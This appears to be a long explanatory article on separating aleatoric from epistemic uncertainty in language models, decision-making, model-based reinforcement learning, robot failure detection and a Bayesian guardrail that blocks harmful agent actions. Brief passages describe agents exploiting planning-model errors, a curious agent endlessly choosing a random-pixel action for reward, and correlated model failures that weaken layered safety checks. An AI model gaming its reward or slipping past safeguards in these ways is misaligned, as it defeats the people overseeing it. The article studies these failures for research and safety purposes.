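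They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten data sets, drawing ten answers per question for each method. On every data set, total uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones more often, on average, than self-inconsistency did. The improvement was 15 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 14 points on questions within a conversation, and 13 points on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-inconsistency, the wrong ones had clearly more cross-model disagreement. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers ranked above right ones rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

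The practical benefit was smaller. When the models declined to answer the most uncertain fifth of questions, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, but fell from 54.8% to 54.2% on mathematical word problems. Disagreement between models is also a poor warning sign on tasks such as summarising news, because good summaries can differ. If all the models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will agree on it.

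Hamidieh and colleagues call self-inconsistency aleatoric and cross-model disagreement epistemic. These names are misleading here, because a model that gives a different birthplace for the same person each time is inconsistent because it lacks the information, which is epistemic uncertainty. Their results support the claim that comparing models helps detect errors more strongly than the claim that their method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

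### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely.

In the first, the model ends its response with a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

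Training barely changed accuracy (34.5% before, 35.8% after), but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

In the second, the model can write the marker "uncertain" during its reasoning, which a retrieval system can use as a signal to look something up. The reward is 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Using the marker once therefore gives a higher expected reward if the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Across six data sets, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the model had previously left out the required answer line in about 41% of responses, so some of the gain may come from better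 formatting.

Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer an "epistemic" error if its stated confidence is above 0.5, and an "aleatoric" error otherwise. A model that doesn't know where Judi Dench was born and says so has epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, but its wrong guess would count as an aleatoric error here. The reported fall in epistemic errors from 92.4% to 34.9% of all errors therefore means that the model was less often confident when wrong, not that it knew more. They also write that a language model assigned the labels after reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated confidence, which does not fit their definition.

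Stated confidence could still help with open questions, because it concerns whether an answer is acceptable, not whether the model would repeat it. A model that knows several suitable diabetes drugs can be 95% confident in "metformin" even if it names metformin only a third of the time. Stated confidence does not help with a coin toss, where 50% confidence could come from either noise or ignorance.

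Other developers train models to keep a wide range of valid answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested models from 2025 that were trained this way and found them only marginally easier to check for errors. The Scientist AI proposal would change the training data instead, so that a model learns to distinguish what someone wrote from what is true.

### Agents that can ask questions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric does not suit conversational agents. Whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the agent asks another question, as in their chatbot example. They propose studying three things instead: uncertainty about what the user wants, how to choose follow-up questions, and how to explain the remaining uncertainty in words.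 For example, an agent could name the competing answers and say what would decide between them.

They write the effect of an unknown task as P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) · P(t | x), where x is the conversation, y the response and t a task the user might have in mind. In their view, this uncertainty is neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. But the formula is the posterior predictive with tasks in place of theories. On the Bayesian view, uncertainty about the task is epistemic, and asking a follow-up question is a way to collect data.

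Kirchhof and colleagues also give reasons for keeping the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It is useful for choosing training data, and the two terms quickly convey a method's purpose. They grant that software deciding whether to withhold an answer needs a number to compare with a threshold. The table of four questions suggests another reason, since an agent has to recognise its own ignorance to know when to look something up. Two labels are still too few to guide all its choices, because it should look up Judi Dench's birthplace, ask what the user means by mixing up letters, and list several diabetes drugs.

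### What would settle the matter

These tests of the split used models well behind the best of late 2026. *ProbabilityBench* includes newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models read short invented case files, along with 25 example cases and their outcomes, and estimate how likely an event is, such as a company defaulting. Of the 16 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on one of the three tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two.

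More examples did not always help. When a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, predicted whether scientific papers would be accepted, its average excess loss rose from 0.29 bits with no examples to 0.59 bits with 50. The results varied considerably between repetitions, but an ideal learner would improve on average.

The benchmark scores a single probability per case, so it does not test whether a model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Its design would allow such a test, because researchers can add noise by hiding facts from the case files and vary how much the model knows by giving it more or fewer examples. They could then reveal the outcome of one case, as in pair prediction, ask about a second case with an identical file, and compare the change in the model's forecast with that of an ideal Bayesian.

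Factual questions need a different test because their answers depend on what a model learned in training. The proposed experiment with invented training material already includes questions whose answers are missing from that material. Researchers could add questions with several right answers and questions about a name shared by two invented people, then compare only questions on which the model's answers vary equally in meaning. Semantic entropy could not separate these questions because it measures only that variation. If a probe or the model's stated confidence could still identify the questions with missing answers, it would be detecting missing knowledge rather than variation in the model's answers.

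## When does the split change the right decision?

For a single choice among fixed options, the split between noise and ignorance makes no difference to which option is best. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a if the outcome is y. With weight w(T) on theory T, the expected loss of a is

Σ w(T) · [Σ p(y | T) · ℓ(a, y)] = Σ [Σ w(T) · p(y | T)] · ℓ(a, y)

= Σ p̄(y) · ℓ(a, y).

The last line contains only the posterior predictive p̄. If two sets of theories average to the same forecast, every action has the same expected loss under both.

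The two rain theories have equal weight and give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Carrying an umbrella has a loss of 4, and getting wet has a loss of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 9 under one theory and 3 under the other. The average is 6, the same as under a single theory that gave 0.6, so carrying the umbrella is better. Someone who trusted only the second theory would leave it at home, so the decision depends on averaging the theories, but not on how far apart they are for a given average.

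*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) derives this result for a system that learns from data, and *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) derives it for economics. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related claim that prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes likely to include the true one, add nothing for a decision-maker who already knows the joint probabilities of the evidence and the outcome.

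The proof assumes that nobody can gather more evidence before the decision, that the loss depends on one outcome, and that the decision-maker cares only about expected loss. Many real decisions violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Paying for a test toss

Suppose a player wins $100 for correctly calling a coin toss, and can buy a test toss beforehand. The coin is either fair or a trick coin with two identical faces.

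| | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winnings without a test | $50 | $50 |
| Expected winnings after a test | $50 | $100 |
| Value of the test | $0 | $50 |

This *value of information* is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after seeing the new data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, for an exact Bayesian, it equals the model's own estimate of the expected reduction in uncertainty, provided the same loss defines both the decision and the uncertainty.

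Epistemic uncertainty in bits is a poor guide to the value of learning which rain theory is true. If carrying the umbrella has a loss of 4, learning the true theory reduces the expected loss from 4 to 3.5, because leaving the umbrella at home is better under the drier theory. If carrying it has a loss of 2, carrying it is best under both theories and the information is worthless, even though the epistemic uncertainty is 0.296 bits in both cases. When the epistemic uncertainty is zero, the information is always worthless, because theories that give the same outcome probabilities lead to the same decision.

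Engineers face this choice when they decide what to investigate. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives the example of a levee whose strength is fixed but unknown, while the highest water level varies by chance. It recommends that in some such cases analysts first average over the chance variation, then measure how much the expected result depends on each unknown. Otherwise, the analysis may rank the water level as the most important input, although no study could reveal how high next year's flood will be.

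An action taken for its reward can also provide information. Wen and colleagues describe a row of slot machines, all but one of which pay out at random half the time. The last machine either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The forecast for the first play is therefore 50% on every machine, but if each win is worth $1, a player who tries the last machine first, and leaves it if it fails, wins an average of $74.75 over 100 rounds, compared with $50 for a player who never tries it.

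Wen and colleagues prove that a forecaster that can't store all its data needs more than single forecasts, even if it is judged on one forecast at a time. For example, a program that stores only "50%" for a coin can't determine whether seeing a head should raise its next forecast of heads to 100% or leave it at 50%.

### A thousand machines

Suppose a company owns 1,000 machines, each with a 1% chance of failing this year. In one case, the failures are independent noise. In a second, there is a 1% chance that all the machines share a design flaw that will make every one fail. In a third, each machine independently has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault that makes it certain to fail.

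| | Independent noise | Shared flaw | Separate hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty per machine (bits) | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Epistemic uncertainty per machine (bits) | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 30 failures | under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | under 1 in 10 million |

If each failure costs $1,000, the expected cost is $10,000 in all three cases, and the company doesn't need to know which applies. The difference matters when the total loss isn't proportional to the number of failures. With 30 spares, the company is almost certain to keep running in the first and third cases, but if there is a shared flaw, it will be 970 machines short.

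The two uncertainty estimates are identical for the shared flaw and the separate faults, so they don't show the danger. Shared noise can be dangerous too. A power surge with a known 1% chance of destroying every machine would count as purely aleatoric. The company needs a joint prediction for all the machines.

Partial ignorance also creates dependence, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn engineers who calculate the reliability of whole systems. Suppose backup pumps share a failure rate that is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, and fail independently given that rate. Averaged over the two rates, each pump has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that two pumps both fail is the average of the squared rates, 0.0181%, almost twice the 0.01% an engineer would get by multiplying 1% by 1%. The error grows with the number of backups, and for four pumps the true figure is 6.5 times the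 naive one.

Language models that check or advise one another raise the same problem. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging forecasts from N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies tended to be right or wrong together. A simulated market of ten copies was 67.6% accurate, no better than a single copy, which was 70.2% accurate.

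Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, which weakens layered safeguards. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that this excess agreement can almost vanish with a different baseline for what independent models would do, such as one that allows for some questions being hard for every model. But someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes needs to know how likely both are to fail, whether because the question is hard or because the models share a defect.

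### Asking someone else, or declining

Simeone suggests two ways to score the option of declining a question. The first is a fixed penalty. The two-line proof still applies in that case, and the system should decline when its best answer has a higher expected loss than the penalty, so only total uncertainty matters. The second is to score what happens after the system passes the question on, which depends on what the next person knows.

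Suppose that person knows the right theory and charges a fee of k. The expected loss from asking is k plus the average loss that would remain within the theories, which is the aleatoric part. Asking therefore beats answering at once if

total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty > k,

that is, if the epistemic part exceeds the fee. All these quantities must use the loss that applies to the decision.

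The X-ray system described earlier gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. In this example, we assign a loss of 10 to a wrong decision, 2 to consulting a specialist, and 4 to declining to decide.

| Expected loss | Decide now | Ask the specialist | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist can tell from the X-ray | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody can tell from the X-ray | 5 | 7 | 4 |

High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to ask the specialist, while high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to decline or, if it costs less, to take another X-ray from a different angle. A system that reports only the 50% would have to treat both patients the same way.

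The rule fails if the second opinion comes from a source with the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller of the kind Papamarkou and colleagues propose for directing language models gives some code a 60% chance of passing its tests. It can consult a safety checker that flags 10% of good code and 40% of bad code. Releasing good code gains 10 and releasing bad code loses 10, so releasing the code without the checker is worth 2 on average. Holding back flagged code raises the average to 3, so the check is worth up to 1. A second checker that always repeats the first one's verdict is worth nothing, but a controller that wrongly treated the two as independent would value it at 0.42. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend passing the decision to a human when the controller's confidence is fragile.

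### Disliking unknown odds

So far, the decision-maker has wanted only to minimize expected loss. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people seem to want something else. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or green in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

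Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in 1989 to allow for such choices. The decision-maker judges each action by the worst distribution in a credal set C:

V(a) = minimum over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

where u is the utility of the result. In the *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, the theories keep their weights:

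V(a) = Σ w(T) · φ(E_T[u(a)]).

If φ is linear, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, like a square root, a good result under one theory doesn't fully make up for an equally bad one under another. Marinacci interprets this as a stronger aversion to uncertainty about theories than to the noise within them.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all green, with equal weights in the smooth model. A winning bet pays 1, and φ is the square root:

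| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected utility | Maxmin | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Black | 0 or 2/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Black or green | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.816 |
| Red or green | 1/3 or 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.789 |

Both models reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, whereas expected utility values the bets within each pair equally. The smooth decision-maker values the bet on black the same as a bet with a known chance of winning of 0.408², or 1/6.

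The meaning of the weights in the smooth model is less clear. Denti and Pomatto point out in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* that if the weights measure a person's confidence in their own beliefs, no obvious evidence could reveal them, and one could then ask how confident the person is in that confidence. They prefer to read the weights as beliefs about which law governs the world, such as the contents of the urn, which somebody could check afterwards. They prove that a person's choices determine both the weights and the person's attitude to ambiguity if observation could in principle identify the true law.

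Maxmin can be justified without appealing to taste. Simeone shows that if the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the action's true expected utility is at least the worst-case value with the same probability. An estimate based only on observed frequencies is too optimistic about half the time in large samples. By Simeone's formula, if 30 of 100 patients react to a drug, the set must extend about 15 percentage points on either side of 30%. A hospital that accepts risks of up to 40% would reject the drug under maxmin, because the worst case is about 45%. With 300 reactions in 1,000 patients, the margin shrinks to 5 points and the hospital would accept the drug.

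### Refusing free information

Critics object that people with these preferences may pay to avoid learning something relevant. In the hallway lamp example, a fair coin sets the near switch and a stranger sets the far one. Before anyone sees the lamp, the chance that the near switch is up is exactly 50%. Seeing the lamp, whether it is on or off, widens that to anywhere from 0% to 100%. If utility equals dollars, a maxmin decision-maker offered either $40 or a bet that pays $100 if the near switch is up values the bet at $50 before seeing the lamp. Afterwards, the bet's worst-case value is zero, so they take the $40.

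They know all this beforehand, so they would pay up to $10 not to look. Their plans are also inconsistent, because they will abandon "look, then bet anyway" whatever they see, even though it seems worth $50 in advance. The smooth model can have the same result. If the stranger either always leaves the switch up or always leaves it down, and the two possibilities have equal weight, the square-root rule values the bet at $50 before looking and $25 after.

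Someone who minimizes expected loss never has this problem, because they can always ignore what they learn. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) similarly shows that a prediction never has negative value to such a person if they know the true probabilities.

Defenders have several replies, each with a drawback. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed ways of updating that preserve the original plan. The decision-maker looks at the lamp and still bets, but the choice must depend on what would have happened if the lamp had shown the opposite. Marciano Siniscalchi's decision-makers foresee that they will change their minds and plan around it, which may mean not looking at the lamp. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the credal sets so that plans stay consistent. In the lamp example, this requires adding distributions until the near switch's initial chance also runs from 0 to 1.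 The decision-maker then takes the $40 from the start, but ignores the fact that a fair coin set the switch.

The objection is strongest when an agent that keeps learning uses maxmin or the smooth model as a general policy. It is weaker for the hospital, which wants a guarantee for one decision and can recalculate the set from all its records when more patients arrive.

### Joint predictions or two numbers?

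The two-line proof also works if y is a list of outcomes. Joint predictions are therefore enough for the company with 1,000 machines, and for the player who can buy a test toss, provided the player's list includes both the test toss and the toss that counts. They are also enough for the X-ray system if it predicts the specialist's opinion together with the right treatment. Wen and colleagues prove that small errors in a joint prediction limit how much reward is lost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, choosing the action that looks best under the approximate prediction loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate prediction from the exact one, measured with natural logarithms. With d = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1.

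In the X-ray case, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are a convenient shortcut that works when the specialist has the knowledge the system lacks. The smooth model requires some version of the split even for a single bet. If the theories are not too far apart, the average chance of winning, m, and the epistemic variance, V, are nearly enough to value the bet. Under the square-root rule, it is worth about as much as a bet with a known chance of m − V/(4m). For a bet on rain with the two rain theories, this gives 0.6 − 0.09/2.4 = 0.5625, while the exact answer is 0.560. If a single theory gave rain a 0.6 chance, the answer would be 0.6.

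A joint prediction for two days governed by the same theory would also supply these numbers, just as predicting pairs of expert answers does. Maxmin requires the credal set itself, which cannot be recovered from a joint prediction that has averaged over the theories.

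## Does the split help agents that plan with learned world models?

A robot pushing a block across a table makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Many such agents learn a *dynamics model*, a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To plan, the agent tries out many sequences of actions in the model, feeding each predicted state back in and adding up the predicted rewards. It then carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total, observes the resulting state and plans again.

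### Why planning finds the model's errors

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value favours plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 15, and the agent will choose the plan with that estimate.

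Bengio and colleagues call the results "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. They attribute them to the overconfidence that maximum-likelihood training can cause. Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well. Nine predict no reward behind a door, one predicts a reward of 50 there, and another route gives a certain reward of 10. An agent that learned only the tenth theory opens the door. An agent that averages over all ten theories expects a reward of 5 from the door, so it takes the other route. In this example, the agent can avoid the mistake by averaging, without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

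*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard such errors are to rule out. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that actually performs better. If policies may change over time in any way, a model is not exploitable only if it ranks all policies in their true order or rates them all the same. This definition is strict because it counts reversals between nearly equal policies, which do little harm. The paper therefore also derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

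### Five networks and twenty imagined futures

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an influential early method for handling uncertainty when planning with neural networks. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the data, to predict a mean and a noise variance for the next state. For each sequence of actions, the planner simulates 20 copies of the robot, called particles. At every step, it draws each particle's next state at random from the distribution predicted by one of the networks.

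Each particle can keep the same network throughout or pick one at random at every step. Suppose half the networks predict that a block drifts 1 cm left per step and half predict that it drifts 1 cm right. After ten steps, particles that keep their network are 10 cm to one side or the other. If they pick a network at random at every step, the drifts mostly cancel and the standard deviation is 3.2 cm. Keeping the network is right if the drift is fixed but unknown. It also makes the split easy to compute, because the variance among particles with the same network is aleatoric and the variance between the networks' averages is epistemic.

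Chua and colleagues removed each part in turn on four simulated tasks, including a running robot called the half-cheetah:

| Model | Predicts noise | Ensemble | Rank by final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PETS model | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| One network with noise | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ensemble without noise | No | Yes | 3 |
| One network without noise | No | No | 4 |

The full model was best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and the two partial versions were close behind it. The choice of model mattered more than how the particles moved between networks. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times less data than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading methods that learn without a dynamics model. Those ratios measure the overall benefit of planning with a good model, not just the benefit of modeling uncertainty.

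The ranking shows that representing both kinds of uncertainty helped, but the planner never separated them. It scored each action sequence by its average reward over all 20 particles, which treats both kinds alike. Chua and colleagues left the use of epistemic uncertainty for exploration to later work. Simulated tasks like these also have almost no randomness, so much of the "noise" the networks learned was probably their own error.

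Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) do use the split in a later variant, described in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They filter out aleatoric uncertainty when planning, and report higher rewards and faster learning than related methods on tasks with added disturbances. They also change the loss function and add dropout, so the filter may not be responsible for the gain.

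### The noisy television

An agent without a task can still collect data for its model if it has a reason to go somewhere new. One approach rewards the agent for surprise, measured by the model's prediction error. This fails in front of a television that shows random noise. If each dot on the screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error stays at 0.25, so the agent keeps watching for the reward.

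*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added a television to a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough time. In the maze experiments of *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), one curious agent found an action that filled its view with random pixels and then chose it endlessly.

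*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) instead rewards the agent for the variance among five networks' predictions. If each network trains on its own resample of n frames, the variance between their predictions for a dot on the television is about 0.25/n. After 100 frames it is about 0.0025, so the agent gets little reward for watching the television.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. A zero always led to another zero, while a one led to a random digit from two to nine. With enough data, the reward for disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, but the reward for prediction error stayed higher for the ones. In a maze, the two rewards worked about equally well without a television, and disagreement worked better with one. On a real robot arm, 67% of the actions of the agent rewarded for disagreement touched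 an unfamiliar object, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The robot result is weaker evidence because the two agents were also trained with different optimization methods.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that checks for disagreement inside its world model before it moves, so it can head for places where it expects to learn. The agent explored without any reward before it was given tasks. On 20 control tasks with only camera images as input, it nearly matched an agent that had received the rewards from the start.

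*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the split matters here only if some places are noisier than others. Suppose the variance between networks is 0.1 in one room and 1 in another. If the noise variance is 1 in both, the totals are 1.1 and 2, so an agent goes to the second room whether it seeks total uncertainty or variance between networks. If the noise variance in the first room is 4 instead, its total is 4.1, and an agent that seeks total uncertainty goes there even though the networks disagree more about the second room.

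The cleanest comparison is in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven kinds of exploration reward on the same base agent. In grid mazes with a noisy television, the methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded, while Plan2Explore and the new method, CIG, kept succeeding. Without the television, the ensemble had no general advantage. In one maze, a method that rewards visiting varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG.

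CIG improves on Plan2Explore by rewarding each discovery only once. An agent learns little from a second visit to a place it couldn't predict the first time, so CIG subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. In one maze without a noisy TV, CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

Exploration is therefore good evidence for the split itself, as long as the ensemble consists of different models. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead samples several futures from one network and treats their spread as ensemble disagreement. On the Bayesian view, that spread is aleatoric because it comes from a single model, so rewarding it could draw an agent back to the noisy television.

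### Penalties for unfamiliar states

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't go and check what it doesn't know, so it has reason to avoid unfamiliar states. Two methods from 2020 do this in different ways. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward,

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty,

where λ sets the degree of caution. MOReL ends an imagined sequence with a large penalty as soon as the networks disagree too much.

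An example with λ = 1 shows when the kind of uncertainty matters:

| Plan | Average predicted reward | Noise (standard deviation) | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Reward minus disagreement | Reward minus total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and steady | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Familiar but noisy | 12 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 6.9 |
| Unfamiliar | 14 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Without a penalty, the agent picks the unfamiliar plan, whose high predicted reward may be a model error. Penalizing either epistemic or total uncertainty prevents this. But penalizing total uncertainty also makes the agent reject the noisy plan, even though that plan is familiar and would earn more on average. If no plan were noisy, the two penalties would be identical.

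MOPO's standard penalty is the largest noise scale that any network in the ensemble predicts, not the disagreement between networks. This penalty can work if predicted noise happens to rise in unfamiliar states, but Chua and colleagues warn that a network's noise estimate can be arbitrary there.

Penalizing disagreement between models doesn't always help. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) used four video models to plan a robot's movements and subtracted a penalty for their disagreement. Performance improved on one of three tasks and was unchanged or slightly worse on the other two.

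When an agent learns from fixed data, the case for penalizing unfamiliar states is stronger than the case for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A direct test would run the same planner with each penalty, including one based only on distance from the training data, and tune λ equally well for each. Some familiar states would have to be noisy, because otherwise the penalties would hardly differ.

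### Networks that agree on a false future

An ensemble's networks can share blind spots, which has become a practical problem in newer world models. These models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predict the next list.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of model used in Dreamer, a widely used agent that learns by practising inside its world model. They started 50-step imagined sequences from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. From unfamiliar states, disagreement among five networks began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The imagined robot had drifted back to situations common in the training data, regardless of what the real robot would have done. The model also systematically overestimated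 rewards in these sequences. Penalising disagreement would do little to correct these overestimates, because the networks agree on them.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested a robot simulation in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. They changed the world partway through and measured how three networks' one-step predictions responded:

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement |
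|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | no physical change | × 1.13 |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. The networks were given a history of three images to work out how the block was moving, but they hardly used it. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. All the training data had the same friction, so the networks could fit the data without learning how a block slides. In Bayesian terms, no hypothesis in the ensemble included a slippery floor.

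The disagreement was still informative under normal conditions. Its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 after 15 imagined steps. The test covers one task, and the three networks had far less training than the released model. But the released model also did not account for the block's motion, so longer training is unlikely to fix the problem. A simpler signal, the difference between the predicted and observed next state, did respond to the slippery floor and roughly doubled. It is available only after the robot has acted, so it can stop a bad plan only after the first step.

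### Robots that detect their own failures

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. It doesn't plan inside a world model, but it raises the same question of when to stop. Some of these networks generate actions from random noise, so a developer can measure the spread of actions from one network or the disagreement between several. Measuring the spread takes less computation, but the spread means something different. The *LM-X* paper (2026) describes a robot model that estimates the scale of its own errors, and states that this estimate "does not isolate epistemic uncertainty".

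Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the two directly. To avoid training several large networks, they made four slightly altered copies of one by adding small random changes to its weights. They then measured the variance of the actions across the original and its copies. For comparison, they computed the same variance across five random actions from the original network. The table shows how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one:

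| Warning signal | Simulation, average of 12 test sets | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between altered copies | 86.6% | 86.2% |
| Variance of one network's actions | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Entropy of one network's hand positions | 84.3% | 71.6% |
| Novelty detector | 73.6% | 94.8% |

Disagreement between networks beat the variance of one network's actions on all 12 simulated test sets, which covered changes to objects, positions and scenery over 6,000 runs. So varying the network is more useful than varying the noise, all else equal. But the entropy of one network's hand positions, which also measures only the spread of its actions, beat disagreement on six of the 12 sets. The way spread is measured can therefore matter as much as whether it comes from noise or from the model.

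The strength of the random changes also needs tuning. Lee and Har used 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 made the signal worse than chance.

On the real robot, the best predictor of failure was the novelty detector, which measures how much a situation differs from the training data and does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. That test had 50 runs and one change, a black cup in place of a green one. In simulation, where the changes were more varied, the same detector scored from 54% to 97%. A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so novelty alone is an unreliable sign that it is about to fail.

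## Does uncertainty over theories make answers about harm safer?

Warning signals such as disagreement and novelty catch many of a robot's failures, but they come with no guarantee. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a guarantee by proposing a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action before an AI agent takes it and blocks the action if a theory that is still plausible gives too high a probability of harm.

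The plausible theories are like a committee of experts whose views all fit the evidence. One expert is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote may go against that expert. If the committee adopts its most worried member's estimate of the danger, that estimate will be at least as high as the right one. That member represents the *cautious theory*, the plausible theory under which harm is most probable.

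Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant wants to try a new additive, and three theories about the additive remain:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Corrosive | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| Explosive | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the last column, about 1%. The probability under the cautious theory is 0.2% if the plausibility cut-off excludes the explosive theory and 90% if it doesn't.

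### Bounds on the true probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues prove one bound for independent observations and another for dependent ones. The first bound requires that the set of theories include the true one, with a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the observations. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, which in the example is the explosive one. After enough observations, the harm probability under the chosen theory is at least as high as under the true theory.

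The proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that the weight of the true theory T* approaches one. From some point on, therefore, no other theory has a higher weight. Let C be the theory that the guardrail picks, w a theory's weight and h its harm probability. Then

w(T*) · h(C) ≥ w(C) · h(C) ≥ w(T*) · h(T*).

The left inequality holds because T* has the highest weight, and the right one because C has the highest product. Dividing by w(T*) gives h(C) ≥ h(T*).

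The proof does not show how many observations are enough. Its conditions also exclude the case at the centre of the Scientist AI proposal, in which two explanations fit all the data equally well but only one predicts harm.

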